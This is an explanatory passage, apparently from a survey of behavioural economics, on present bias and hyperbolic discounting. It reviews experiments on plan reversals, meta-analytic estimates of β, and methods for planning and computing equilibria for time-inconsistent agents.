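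They conclude from this that mistakes cause at least 90 percent of the decline. This conclusion assumes that confident and doubtful people have similar underlying preferences, which may not be true. For example, people who are good with numbers might be both surer of their answers and more patient. Comparing each person's own choices partly answers this objection, because those choices responded less to the delay when the person was less sure than usual.

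Results were similar with real rewards. Another 500 people chose between food-delivery vouchers, each usable for only seven days, with delays of up to a year. These vouchers are harder to save or trade than cash, so participants had less reason to treat the choice as a financial calculation.

Enke and colleagues also deliberately made the questions harder. One group of 153 people saw every payment as a sum to work out, so that $40 appeared as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12". Another 149 saw the delays in a similar form. Both groups had 25 seconds per list. Average uncertainty rose from 22 to 35 percent, and the choices became more hyperbolic. The time limit and the algebra were introduced together, so it isn't clear which had more effect, but neither should change how much a person values next year. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, report that doubtful people were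 twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient, which is another sign that they don't regard their answers as settled preferences.

Subadditivity fits the same explanation. A person who responds too little to the length of an interval will discount each part of it almost as heavily as the whole, so the discounting over the parts adds up to more than the discounting over the whole. Enke and colleagues found as much subadditivity in the mirrors as in the choices about delays, where only uncertain participants showed it.

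### Present bias where there is no present

These mistakes can seriously distort an estimate of β. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to the mirror choices, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also estimated a β of 0.85. In a study of delayed payments, economists would normally take that as clear evidence of present bias. Here every payment was immediate, so β is below 1 only because of the mistakes. Under the fitted function, the value of $50 shrunk once is 50 × 0.85 × 0.96, or about $41, when it is actually worth $48.

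The problem also affects choices about delays. Across all participants whose certainty the researchers measured, the estimated β was 0.72 for decisions the participants had some doubt about and 0.87 for decisions they had no doubt about. (Convex time budgets, by contrast, often give a β close to 1.) Correcting for utility curvature made almost no difference to the link between errors and low values of β.

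A front-end delay largely avoids the distortion. Enke and colleagues compared a wait of four or six months that started immediately with a wait of the same length that started four or six months later. Someone who misjudges a six-month interval should misjudge both waits about equally, so the error mostly cancels. In the three experiments with real or hypothetical delays, the implied yearly loss was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when both payments lay in the future. This difference was unrelated to uncertainty and was no larger for harder questions.

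This effect is small. If a payment loses half its value in a year, a difference of 4 points over a six-month wait corresponds to a β of about 0.96, close to the 0.938 for money that Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimate in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. The true effect may be somewhat larger. In the mirrors, the front-end delay raised the implied loss by 3.8 points instead of lowering it, so errors don't cancel perfectly and may hide some real present bias.

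### Using the curve to forecast choices

A forecaster doesn't always need to know whether an answer is a mistake. A β of 0.85 predicts what Enke and colleagues' participants would accept for "$50 shrunk once" better than the correct arithmetic does, but the prediction would probably fail if a program displayed "$48" beside the question. Likewise, if part of a user's curve for delayed payments comes from the difficulty of the questions, the curve should change when software makes the comparison easier or harder. A program should therefore ask its questions in the form in which the user will later see her decisions.

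The cause matters more when a program predicts a change of mind. Suppose it asks a woman only about choices where the earlier payment comes today, and fits β = 0.72 and δ = 0.96 a month. If she can have $50 now or $60 in a month, the model values the $60 at about $41 and predicts that she will take the $50. If both payments are a year further away, β cancels and the model predicts that she will wait. The program might then offer to lock in her choice of the $60 to protect her from her later impatience. But if she simply treats one month as a long time whenever it falls, she will prefer the $50 in both cases, and there will be no reversal to prevent. Enke and colleagues' data suggest this second explanation, because the hyperbolic curve looked very similar whether the earlier payment came today or in a month.

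A few extra questions with a front-end delay would reveal the difference. For a decision that spans two years, the program should also ask about the full two years, because subadditivity makes it unsafe to multiply the discount factors from two single years. It should fit gains and losses separately and use sums close to those the user will face. Repeating one or two questions would show how far to trust the other answers, since an inconsistent user's curve is more likely to look hyperbolic because of error.

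Nobody yet knows what people's discount functions would look like without these errors. The mirrors show that a population with no time preference at all can produce a hyperbolic curve, but real choices about delay could combine the same errors with a true discount function of almost any shape. Nearly exponential answers don't prove an exponential preference either, because a confident person may just be applying a familiar interest calculation. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Enke and colleagues state their hypothesis only for discount rates over money. They suspect that similar errors affect choices about consumption, which can be just as complicated, but think that testing this will require new kinds of experiment.

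## Evidence that people reverse their own plans

To find out whether a person will still want a plan when its date arrives, an experimenter has to ask them to choose in advance and again on that date.

Present bias is only one reason the second answer might differ. A woman who planned to save $200 may spend it on an unexpected medical bill. Cohen and colleagues don't count this as a reversal, since a sensible plan already allows for emergencies. She might also be hungrier or shorter of cash than she expected, or have answered carelessly the first time. Surprises and careless answers should move people in both directions, whereas present bias moves them towards whatever is more pleasant now. An experiment is therefore most informative when people's circumstances are the same both times and most of those who change their minds move in the same direction.

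### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars, for delivery at a stated time a week later. When the researchers came back, they asked which snack the person wanted to have right then, without mentioning the earlier choice. Some people felt they should take what they had chosen before, but the researchers told them they could have any of the snacks.

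Asked a week ahead, 51 percent of people chose an unhealthy snack, but 83 percent did on the day. The counts for each group imply that 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only 5 of the 101 who had planned an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. If people had answered carelessly, roughly equal numbers would have switched each way. New information is also an unlikely cause, because people learn little about apples or Snickers bars in a week.

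Hunger did affect the plans. Read and van Leeuwen approached some people right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and they also varied the time of delivery. Among people choosing for the same time of day, those who were hungry when they planned picked an unhealthy snack about 20 percentage points more often. But misjudged appetite can't explain the whole shift. One group of 50 had just eaten both when they planned and when the snacks were delivered, so they could judge next week's appetite by today's. Only 26 percent of them planned an unhealthy snack, but about 70 percent took one.

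Both kinds of snack arrived at the same moment, so these people were not choosing between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Read and van Leeuwen explain the reversal by the timing of each snack's effects. Suppose that a healthy snack gives 25 units of utility when the person eats it and 200 in the next period, and an unhealthy one gives 100 in each. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the values at the moment of eating are

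healthy: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125
unhealthy: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

One period earlier, β applies to every benefit and cost, so the apple is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100. The person plans to eat the apple but takes the chocolate when the time comes. A program that plans meals or exercise has to model when the benefits and costs arrive, because it could not detect this conflict from the date of the meal alone.

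### Juice within minutes

In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) used much shorter delays. Thirsty participants made choices such as 2 ml of a drink now or 3 ml in five minutes (example quoted in Bownds, 2007). Brain scans showed that limbic areas, which respond to rewards, were more active when one of the drinks was immediate than when both were delayed. Areas associated with planning responded similarly in both cases. When the researchers postponed every drink by ten minutes, the difference in the limbic areas disappeared.

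For a thirsty person, the present may last less than ten minutes. But the participants did not revisit an earlier choice, so the experiment shows that they responded to immediacy, not that they changed their plans. Brain activity is also less direct evidence of what a person will do than her choices are.

### Planning tedious work

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, compared plans about work with plans about money in the same people. They recruited 102 participants at Berkeley for seven weeks and paid $100 at the end to those who finished. The work was transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, in tasks that took just under a minute each.

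In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. The exchange rate varied, so doing one more task in week 2 saved between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2 they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then drew one decision at random, and the participant had to do the work it specified. Before choosing in each week, participants completed ten tasks of each kind, so they knew how tedious the work was and had done the same amount of it that day both times.

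On average, participants assigned about 9 percent more tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead than when week 2 arrived. A simple case shows what β this might correspond to. Suppose that the discomfort of a week's work rises with the square of the number of tasks, including ten compulsory ones, and that a person has 50 further tasks to divide at a rate of one for one. If she has no steady discounting, she plans 25 for each week. If her β is 0.88, then on the day she wants

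today's tasks + 10 = 0.88 × (next week's tasks + 10),

so she does about 23 now and leaves 27 for later.

The same people hardly changed their plans about money. In week 1 they divided $20 between weeks 4 and 7, and in week 4 they did so again, when the earlier payment was available immediately in cash. They moved 47 cents more to the earlier date, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β for money of 0.974, or 0.988 when they used only the three-week delays.

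Halevy doubts that the contrast comes from the difference between work and money. Participants made their advance decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online. The researchers also gave the advance decisions only a 10 percent chance of counting and the later ones a 90 percent chance. The dice experiments described earlier showed that such chances can affect how people divide things over time. In a follow-up that removed the unequal chances, the gap was significant only at high interest rates.

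Experiments may also miss some present bias when they carry out only one of a participant's decisions, drawn at random. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days in advance or when the work was about to begin. Present bias was far greater when the worker's choice was certain to take effect than when it might not. If that result holds up, experiments with random draws will tend to underestimate how often people abandon plans in ordinary life, where choices usually do take effect.

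Another explanation is optimism. A person may assign work to next week because she expects to have more free time then, and she may make the same mistake every week. She would then repeatedly have less time than she expected and postpone the work, as she would if she had present bias. Gibson reports an experiment on effort that distinguishes the two explanations by how people respond to information about their own past choices. The results refute the hypothesis that present bias alone explains changed plans, and they are consistent with optimism. They also suggest that showing people their past choices can reduce procrastination, and a planning program could easily display this record.

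### Predicting one's own choices

Economists call a time-inconsistent person sophisticated if she correctly foresees her change of mind and naive if she doesn't foresee it at all. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measured this foresight directly. They asked 100 participants how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates, and had them predict their own future choices about immediate work.

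In Augenblick and Rabin's study, participants chose how much work to do for wages. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave an estimated present-bias parameter β of 0.83, and their predictions showed little sign that they expected this. A program that only asks its user "Will you stick to this?" may therefore get a confident yes from someone who won't. The size of the error is less certain than its direction because, as Cerrone et al. point out, designs of this kind rely on the assumption that present bias and awareness of it are the same for effort and money. If they differ, the estimates mix the values for effort with those for money.

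### Money and food in four Chinese schools

Most of the people in these laboratory studies were students at selective universities, who may have unusually good self-control. In *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020) studied 697 students at four public high schools in Guiyang. The sample was relatively poor, with an average age of 16. The students divided money, healthy food and unhealthy food between two dates four weeks apart. They chose once when both dates were in the future and again when the earlier date had arrived. The researchers held both sessions during lessons, and every student completed them.

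When the earlier date was the day of the choice, students took 7 percent more money and 4.2 percent more food for that date than they had planned. The estimates of β were 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. These students were therefore at least as present-biased about money as about food, whereas the Berkeley participants were less present-biased about money than about work.

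The β for money is hard to reconcile with the 7 percent shift. Cheung and colleagues found that the students' utility for money was nearly linear. With exactly linear utility and no steady discounting, someone with a β of 0.65 would plan to wait at any positive interest rate but refuse on the day to wait for less than 54 percent. She would reverse her plan almost completely at three of the seven rates in the main set of budgets (11, 25 and 43 percent), a much larger change than 7 percent. The students' answers must have been noisy or very different from one another, so the 7 percent is a safer guide to how far a typical plan moved.

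The design doesn't rule out a shortage of cash as an explanation either. A student whose pocket money had run low by the second session would have taken more money early even without present bias.

### When one day's answers predict a change of plan

Halevy's experiment, which the opening section used to separate stationarity from time consistency, also shows how well one day's answers predict whether a person will keep to a plan. Of his 117 students, 66 gave stationary answers on the first day, which suggests that they would be consistent, and 41 of them kept to their plans. Of the other 51, 36 changed their minds. A program that predicted who would change from the first day's answers would have been right about 77 students, or 66 percent, compared with 52 percent if it had predicted that everyone would change.

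Halevy ran the experiment again with 59 students who did not know they would face the same choices later. This removed a possible flaw in the main version. There, a coin toss decided whether the earlier or later answer counted, and students could have repeated an answer to hedge. The results were similar, and the same prediction would have been correct for 75 percent of the students.

The changes were also much more evenly balanced than with snacks. Of the 61 students in the main experiment who changed their answer, 37 became less patient than they had planned and 24 became more patient. Tossing a coin for each student would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. Halevy suspects that lack of cash explains many of the changes towards impatience. Twenty-five students took the immediate money in every row of at least one list that offered $100 immediately, and they included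 18 of the 37 who became less patient. A fixed present bias would have led them to make the same choices about immediate money on both days, but only 4 of the 25 did.

| Experiment | New information | Changed needs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | Mostly excluded, since the foods were familiar | Hunger excluded in the groups with the same appetite both times | Excluded as the main cause, since 70 people switched one way and 5 the other |
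| Augenblick and colleagues, effort | Surprise about the tasks excluded; surprise about free time not excluded | Fatigue from the tasks excluded; other demands on time not excluded | Unlikely to cause a consistent shift towards less work now |
| Augenblick and Rabin, effort | Partly excluded, since choices covered many dates | Partly excluded for the same reason | Unlikely to cause a consistent shift towards less work now |
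| Cheung and colleagues, money and food | Not excluded | Shortage of cash and changes in appetite not excluded | Unlikely to cause a consistent shift towards the earlier date |
| Halevy, money | Growing trust in the payments not excluded | Shortage of cash not excluded | Not excluded, since the changes went both ways |

### Pooled estimates of present bias

In a meta-analysis of 86 studies, Cheung and colleagues estimate a present-bias parameter β of 0.938 for money (95 percent interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food.

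These figures imply that people abandon plans to wait for food much more readily than plans to wait for money. If δ is close to 1 and utility is proportional to the amount of the reward, a quasi-hyperbolic discounter plans in advance to wait for any larger, later reward. When the smaller reward becomes available, she takes it unless the later one is more than 1/β times as large. With the β of 0.938 for money, she abandons her plan only if the later reward is less than about 7 percent larger. With the β of 0.750 for food, she abandons it if the later reward is less than about 33 percent larger. She would therefore wait for 20 percent more money but not for 20 percent more food.

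Selective reporting, which probably inflates published discount rates, can also exaggerate present bias. Suppose the true β is 1 and a group of small studies each have a standard error of 0.1. About half will find a β above 1. If researchers publish only the other half, the published estimates will average about 0.92. In larger studies with a standard error of 0.02, the same practice would give an average of about 0.98.

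Cheung and colleagues corrected their estimate for money and found no evidence of selective reporting for other rewards. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, found modest selective reporting, which seemed stronger for effort. They collected 220 estimates from 28 articles, all based on the budget method. Before correction, one of their models gave an average β of 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. They concluded that the corrected β is close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. One of their corrections gave a β of 0.993 for effort, which would remove nearly all of the present bias. This isn't strong evidence, because it extrapolates from 24 estimates in nine studies to a perfectly precise study, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on the correction.

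Most experiments in this field compare choices made on a single day, so their β may not match how far people depart from their plans. A program can reasonably use a pooled β as its prior for a new user, especially for food or work, but it should replace that prior with an estimate based on what the user planned and then did.

### How soon is "now"?

Experimenters often deliver "immediate" payments a few hours after the choice, as Andreoni and Sprenger did. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, in *How Soon is Now*, tested whether this delay matters. They gave convex time budgets to 494 people in Kenya and paid them through M-Pesa, which transfers money to a mobile phone. Some participants could receive same-day payments right after the session, while others had to wait until the close of business.

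Balakrishnan and colleagues found present bias, with an estimated β between 0.902 and 0.924, when same-day payments came right after the session. They found none when people had to wait until the end of the day. Imai and colleagues saw a similar pattern across studies of money, where β was lower if participants received the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than if it came later that day. They also cite work by Ned Augenblick on effort, in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias.

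This may explain why Andreoni and Sprenger found no present bias. It can't explain every such result, because the Berkeley participants received cash on the spot and still showed little present bias. Perhaps they already had enough money that a few extra dollars didn't change what they could buy that day. The Kenyan result could also reflect a preference for certainty, since a payment that arrives before the participant leaves is more certain than one promised for the evening.

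If the effect does fade within hours, a quasi-hyperbolic model with monthly periods puts the boundary between present and future in the wrong place. It treats everything this month as equally tempting, so it would predict no benefit from asking a user in the morning what she wants for dinner. The evidence suggests that her morning answer would be much closer to her long-run plan than a choice made at the table.

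### What demand for commitment shows

A person uses a commitment device to restrict or penalise her own later choices. Someone who expects to keep to her plan has no reason to want one, even if she is naive and her expectation is wrong. A person who chooses a device that offers no other benefit therefore probably foresees changing her mind.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a Philippine bank offered 710 existing or former clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a balance the client had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 percent of the clients opened one. After a year, average balances had grown 81 percentage points more among all clients offered the account than in the control group. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions looked present-biased were more likely to open an account.

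The random assignment is good evidence that the offer increased saving in the bank. It is weaker evidence of why people accepted, since a locked account could also help a client refuse requests from relatives. The hypothetical questions were also a noisy measure. According to Augenblick and colleagues, about 47 percent of the people gave inconsistent answers, and only about 60 percent of those inconsistencies were in the direction of present bias.

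In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let participants commit to that week's plan for the work by raising its chance of taking effect from 10 to 90 percent, which made it harder to change their minds later. When neither option carried a bonus, 59 percent chose the commitment, but demand disappeared when it meant giving up money. With 80 participants, 59 percent is close to what coin tosses would produce. The better evidence is that participants who had shown present bias in their work chose the commitment, while the others did not.

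Take-up of commitment devices varies widely in other studies. Halevy cites 35 percent for pay schemes that let workers commit themselves and 11 percent for savings accounts meant to help people stop smoking. Gibson suggests that optimism explains low take-up, because people who expect next week to be easier see no need to bind themselves. Paying for a restriction is a more convincing sign that people know they may reverse their plans than accepting a free one. In their school study, Cheung and colleagues cite work by Frank Schilbach in which low-income workers in India gave up substantial sums to set themselves incentives to stay sober.

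Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found a serious problem with inferring awareness from take-up alone. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too little, and others that penalised them for going too often. Many people accepted the first kind, and they did exercise more, but about half of them also accepted a contract to exercise less. Few people can have needed both kinds, so many must have misjudged what the contracts were worth or been inclined to say yes.

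People's decisions to take up a contract also had little connection with how time-inconsistent they were or believed themselves to be. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Demand should have risen if the contracts mainly attracted people who understood their own inconsistency. A planning program should therefore not treat a user's click on "lock my savings" as proof that she foresees a lapse. It could first ask her to predict how often she will want to withdraw the money, then compare her prediction with what she does over a few months while the money is unlocked.

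## Planning with exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

A program can use a person's fitted discount function to compare whole plans. Most plans involve several decisions, and the discount function alone doesn't determine what she will do at the later ones. Under exponential discounting this isn't a problem, because she will want to continue with whatever plan was best at the start. Under hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the program must also make an assumption about her later choices, and different assumptions can lead to very different plans.

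### The Bellman equation

Planning programs usually describe a problem with states, actions and rewards. A state contains everything about the person's situation that matters for the future, such as her savings and the month. The reward is the utility she gets in the current period. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. With exponential discounting, the value V of the best policy satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

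V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + δ·E[V(s′)] }

Here r(s, a) is the reward from taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over chance events.

The equation holds because an exponential discounter values a series of rewards at

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + … = r₀ + δ(r₁ + δr₂ + …).

The expression in brackets is exactly what she will want to maximise next period, so the continuation she prefers today is the one she will still prefer tomorrow. The program can therefore solve the last period first and work backwards, storing one number for each state.

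A hyperbola with k = 1 gives weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ to the first three periods. The value of three rewards is then

r₀ + ½r₁ + ⅓r₂ = r₀ + ½(r₁ + ⅔r₂),

but next period she will maximise r₁ + ½r₂. In the gym example from the opening section, the expression in brackets is −16 + 20 = 4 before she buys the membership, so she plans to exercise. Once she has it, the same two steps are worth −1 to her. No single value for "being a gym member" is right for both decisions.

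### Committed, naive and sophisticated planning

Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy for an agent whose preferences change in this way. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and follows it whatever it later prefers. A naive agent recomputes the best plan at every step and takes that plan's first action. A sophisticated agent chooses the best action given what it will actually do later. In the gym example, the resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, the naive agent buys it and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never buys it. Under exponential discounting, all three policies are the same.

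A committed agent may need to remember how long ago it made its plan, because the right action in a state can depend on when the agent reaches it. Naive and sophisticated agents don't need to, because they always apply the same discount function starting from the current moment.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows how much the differences can matter. A person has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so she loses 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of utility, depending on which one she misses. The reward comes later and is the same whenever she writes the report, so she only needs to compare the losses. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

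A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on date 1, when it requires the least sacrifice. The table shows what happens when β is 0.5.

| Date | Naive comparison | Naive choice | Sophisticated comparison | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 now, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on date 2 | Waits | 3 now, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on date 2 | Waits |
| 2 | 5 now, or 0.5 × 8 = 4 on date 3 | Waits | 5 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 on date 4 | Writes the report |
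| 3 | 8 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 on date 4 | Waits | 8 now, or 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 on date 4 | Would wait |
| 4 | No choice left | Writes the report at a cost of 13 | No choice left | Would have to write it |

Each time the naive person puts off the report, she expects to write it the following week. The sophisticated person reasons backwards from the last date. She sees that she would wait on date 3, so if she doesn't write the report on date 2, she will write it on date 4 at a cost of 13. She therefore writes it on date 2. She can predict this on date 1, so she can safely watch the first film.

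A committed planner who makes her plan on date 1 also chooses date 2, because 2.5 is less than 3. Commitment preserves only the preferences she has when she commits. If she had planned a week earlier, all four costs would have been in the future, β would have cancelled out, and she would have chosen date 1.

Partial foresight may not help at all. Suppose the person's β is 0.5 but she believes it will be 0.65 from next week on. On date 2 she predicts that she will write the report on date 3, since 8 is less than 0.65 × 13 = 8.45. She therefore waits, and eventually writes it on date 4, as the fully naive person does. If she instead believes her later β will be 0.6, she predicts that she would wait on date 3, since 8 is more than 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, so she writes the report on date 2. A program that predicts someone's behaviour may therefore need to estimate her beliefs about her future β as well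 as β itself.

### When foresight makes things worse

Sophistication can also make a person worse off. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the person has a coupon for one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. A time-consistent person waits for the last film. The naive person uses the coupon on date 3, because 8 now is worth more to her than 0.5 × 13 = 6.5. The sophisticated person knows that she would use the coupon on date 3, so on date 2 she would compare 5 now with 0.5 × 8 = 4 and use it then. On date 1 she therefore compares 3 now with 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and uses the coupon on the worst film.

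She can also act too early on an unpleasant task. Suppose that writing a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday takes 3, 8 or 13 units of effort and brings a later reward of 12, 18 or 18 units. Saturday is best in the long run, with a net gain of 10. But on Saturday she would value working at once at 0.5 × 18 − 8 = 1 and working on Sunday at 0.5 × (18 − 13) = 2.5, so she would put it off. She expects this on Friday, so she compares writing the paper that day, worth 0.5 × 12 − 3 = 3 to her, with writing it on Sunday, worth 2.5, and writes it on Friday.

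O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems of this kind a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same β. They also show that even a slight present bias can do severe harm, but only to naive people when acting has immediate costs, and only to sophisticated people when it has immediate rewards.

Suppose that a task costs 1 unit on the first of 31 dates and 10 percent more on each later date, and that β is 0.9. On each date, a naive person thinks doing the task on the next date would cost 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as doing it now, so she waits until the last date, when it costs 17.4 units. A sophisticated person sees that if she waits on date 1, she will wait again on date 2 and do the task on date 3. On date 1, she weighs that later cost as 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 units, which is more than the current cost of 1 unit, so she does the task immediately.

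### Solving a game between successive selves

Economists treat a sophisticated plan as an equilibrium of a game in which the players are the same person at different dates. Each self makes one decision, cares about all later periods, and takes the later selves' policies as given. If the game has a last date, a program can solve it by backward induction, as in the table.

For the quasi-hyperbolic function this takes little extra work. The program keeps W(s), the ordinary exponential value of what the later selves will do from state s. At each earlier state it chooses the action that maximises

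r(s, a) + βδ·E[W(s′)],

and then, for that action, sets

W(s) = r(s, a) + δ·E[W(s′)].

The second formula leaves out β because earlier selves apply it only once, to everything in their future. With hyperbolic discounting, the program needs a separate value of each state for every delay at which an earlier self might evaluate it. For example, if k = 1, the second of two successive rewards has ½ the weight of the first when the first is immediate, ⅔ when the first is one step away and ¾ when it is two steps away.

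Backward induction can also give more than one answer when a person is indifferent between two later options. Suppose that β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and that on date 2 she can choose between 8 units immediately and 16 units on date 3. She is indifferent, because 0.5 × 16 = 8. On date 1 she can take 5 units and end the game, or wait for the choice on date 2. If she expects to choose the 8 units, waiting is worth 4 on date 1, so she takes the 5. If she expects to choose the 16 units, waiting is worth 8, so she waits. Both plans are sophisticated, but their values on date 1 are 5 and 8. An exponential discounter who was indifferent between the two options on date 2 would also be indifferent between them on date 1, so the tie wouldn't matter.

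Skalse and Abate prove that sophisticated policies can differ in value under hyperbolic discounting too, and that a policy halfway between two of them may not be sophisticated. In this example, someone who expected to choose each option on date 2 half the time would value waiting at 6, so she would have no reason to take the 5. To get a unique answer, Skalse and Abate select the sophisticated policy that chooses with equal probability among equally good actions. This is a convention, and using it to predict a person means assuming that she breaks ties the same way.

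Problems without a last date are harder because backward induction has no starting point. Suppose a person must eventually do a task that costs 10 units, and each date she puts it off adds a fee of 2 on the next date. Again β is 0.5 and δ is 1. If she expects to do the task tomorrow, she waits today, since 0.5 × (2 + 10) = 6 is less than 10. If she expects never to do it, the fees grow without limit, so she does it now. So if her policy depends only on whether the task is still undone, neither "always act" nor "always wait" is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, she acts with a probability of 20 percent on each date. If she waits today, she then expects to finish in five dates, so waiting costs 0.5 × (5 × 2 + 10) = 10, the same as acting now.

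Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, allow random choices for this reason. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes a problem by its states, actions and rewards.) They add a small bonus for randomness to the rewards and prove that an equilibrium exists. They then let the bonus shrink to zero and show that an equilibrium of the original problem remains. Their proof covers problems with infinitely many states and with several sources of inconsistency besides discounting.

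Finding the equilibrium can be difficult. A standard method for exponential discounting is policy iteration, in which a program calculates the value of its current policy, switches to the best actions given those values, and repeats. Each round makes the policy at least as good in every state, so the method can't cycle in a finite problem. This guarantee doesn't hold for a time-inconsistent agent, because a change that the present self likes can make matters worse for other selves. Cao and Wang prove that their version of the method converges quickly if discounting is strong enough. They also give an example with two states and weak discounting in which there is only one equilibrium, but the program can alternate forever between two other policies. Planning for retirement savings or long-term health requires weak discounting, so designers shouldn't assume that a policy is an equilibrium just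 because the program has run for many rounds.

Some of these games have exact solutions. Yan, Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, study a firm whose managers are present-biased and know it. The "present" lasts for a random time, so the modeller chooses its average length instead of dividing time into fixed periods. In equilibrium the managers pay dividends once the firm's cash reaches a threshold, which is lower than it would be under exponential discounting. They therefore start paying out sooner, which makes the firm worth less. The managers foresee this loss but can't avoid it without a way to commit themselves.

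### Weights that change with the agent's age

The difficulties so far come from applying the same non-exponential function afresh at every date. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the function change as the agent gets older. At age j the agent gives a weight d(j, t) to a reward on date t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if

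d(j, t) = α(j)·d(0, t) for every date t from j onwards,

where α(j) is a positive number that depends only on the agent's age. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan is best, so an agent that meets this condition never has a reason to change its mind. If the condition fails, some pair of dates has different relative weights at two ages, and a choice between suitable rewards on those dates produces a reversal.

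The initial weights can therefore have almost any shape, including a hyperbola. Suppose that they are 1/(1 + kt). At age j, the consistent weight for a reward t days later is

D(j + t)/D(j) = (1 + kj)/(1 + kj + kt) = 1/(1 + k′t), where k′ = k/(1 + kj).

The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but its k falls as it ages. The second woman in the opening section, who attached her weights to calendar dates, behaves like this. Her k falls from 0.05 a day at the start to 0.0125 on day 60, so she still waits for the $80.

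Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an agent can do if it uses the same weights at every age. Suppose it can collect a reward only once, and the reward is ½ on the first step, ⅔ on the second, ¾ on the third, and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next one always sees a larger reward in waiting, so it keeps planning to collect on the next step and never does. At the start, an exponential agent with δ = 0.9 values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, so it collects on the third step.

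Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes them inconsistent in this way. Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare because few games have rewards that keep growing if the player waits. Ordinary life does have such rewards, such as savings that a person never spends. Small inconsistencies are less dangerous, because Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much the initial self can lose from later changes of plan. The limit depends on how much the weights change from one age to the next, so rounding errors in an exponential function, for example, can't cause a large loss.

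### Uncertainty about a constant hazard

In 1998, Sozou published a derivation that gives a possible rational explanation for a falling k. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues restate it for artificial agents in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). Suppose a person discounts future payments only because something might prevent them, such as the payer going bankrupt. If this happens at a constant hazard rate λ, a payment survives a delay t with probability e^(−λt). Someone who knows λ therefore discounts exponentially, with δ = e^(−λ).

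If she doesn't know λ, she has to average over its possible values. Suppose that her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Her discount function is then

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This discount function is hyperbolic even though the hazard rate is constant. The discount rate falls with the delay because a payer who is still solvent after a long time probably had a low hazard rate all along.

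As time passes without a bankruptcy, she should lower her estimate of the hazard rate. After j days, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by e^(−λj), the probability that the payer would have survived that long, which gives another exponential distribution with mean k/(1 + kj). This mean equals the k′ that the consistency condition requires, so she follows her original plan. With k = 0.05 a day, her expected hazard rate falls from 5 percent a day at first to 1.25 percent after 60 days. She would switch from the $80 to the $50 on day 60 only if she returned to her original beliefs and ignored 60 days of evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) likewise notes that an agent facing uncertain risk should adapt its preferences as the expected risk falls.

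However, the evidence applies only to the same hazard. If a different payer offers her $50 today or $80 in 30 days, she has learned nothing about him and may reasonably use the original k. She would take his $50 while still waiting for the first payer's $80. A program that compared the two choices without recording who was paying might wrongly classify them as a preference reversal.

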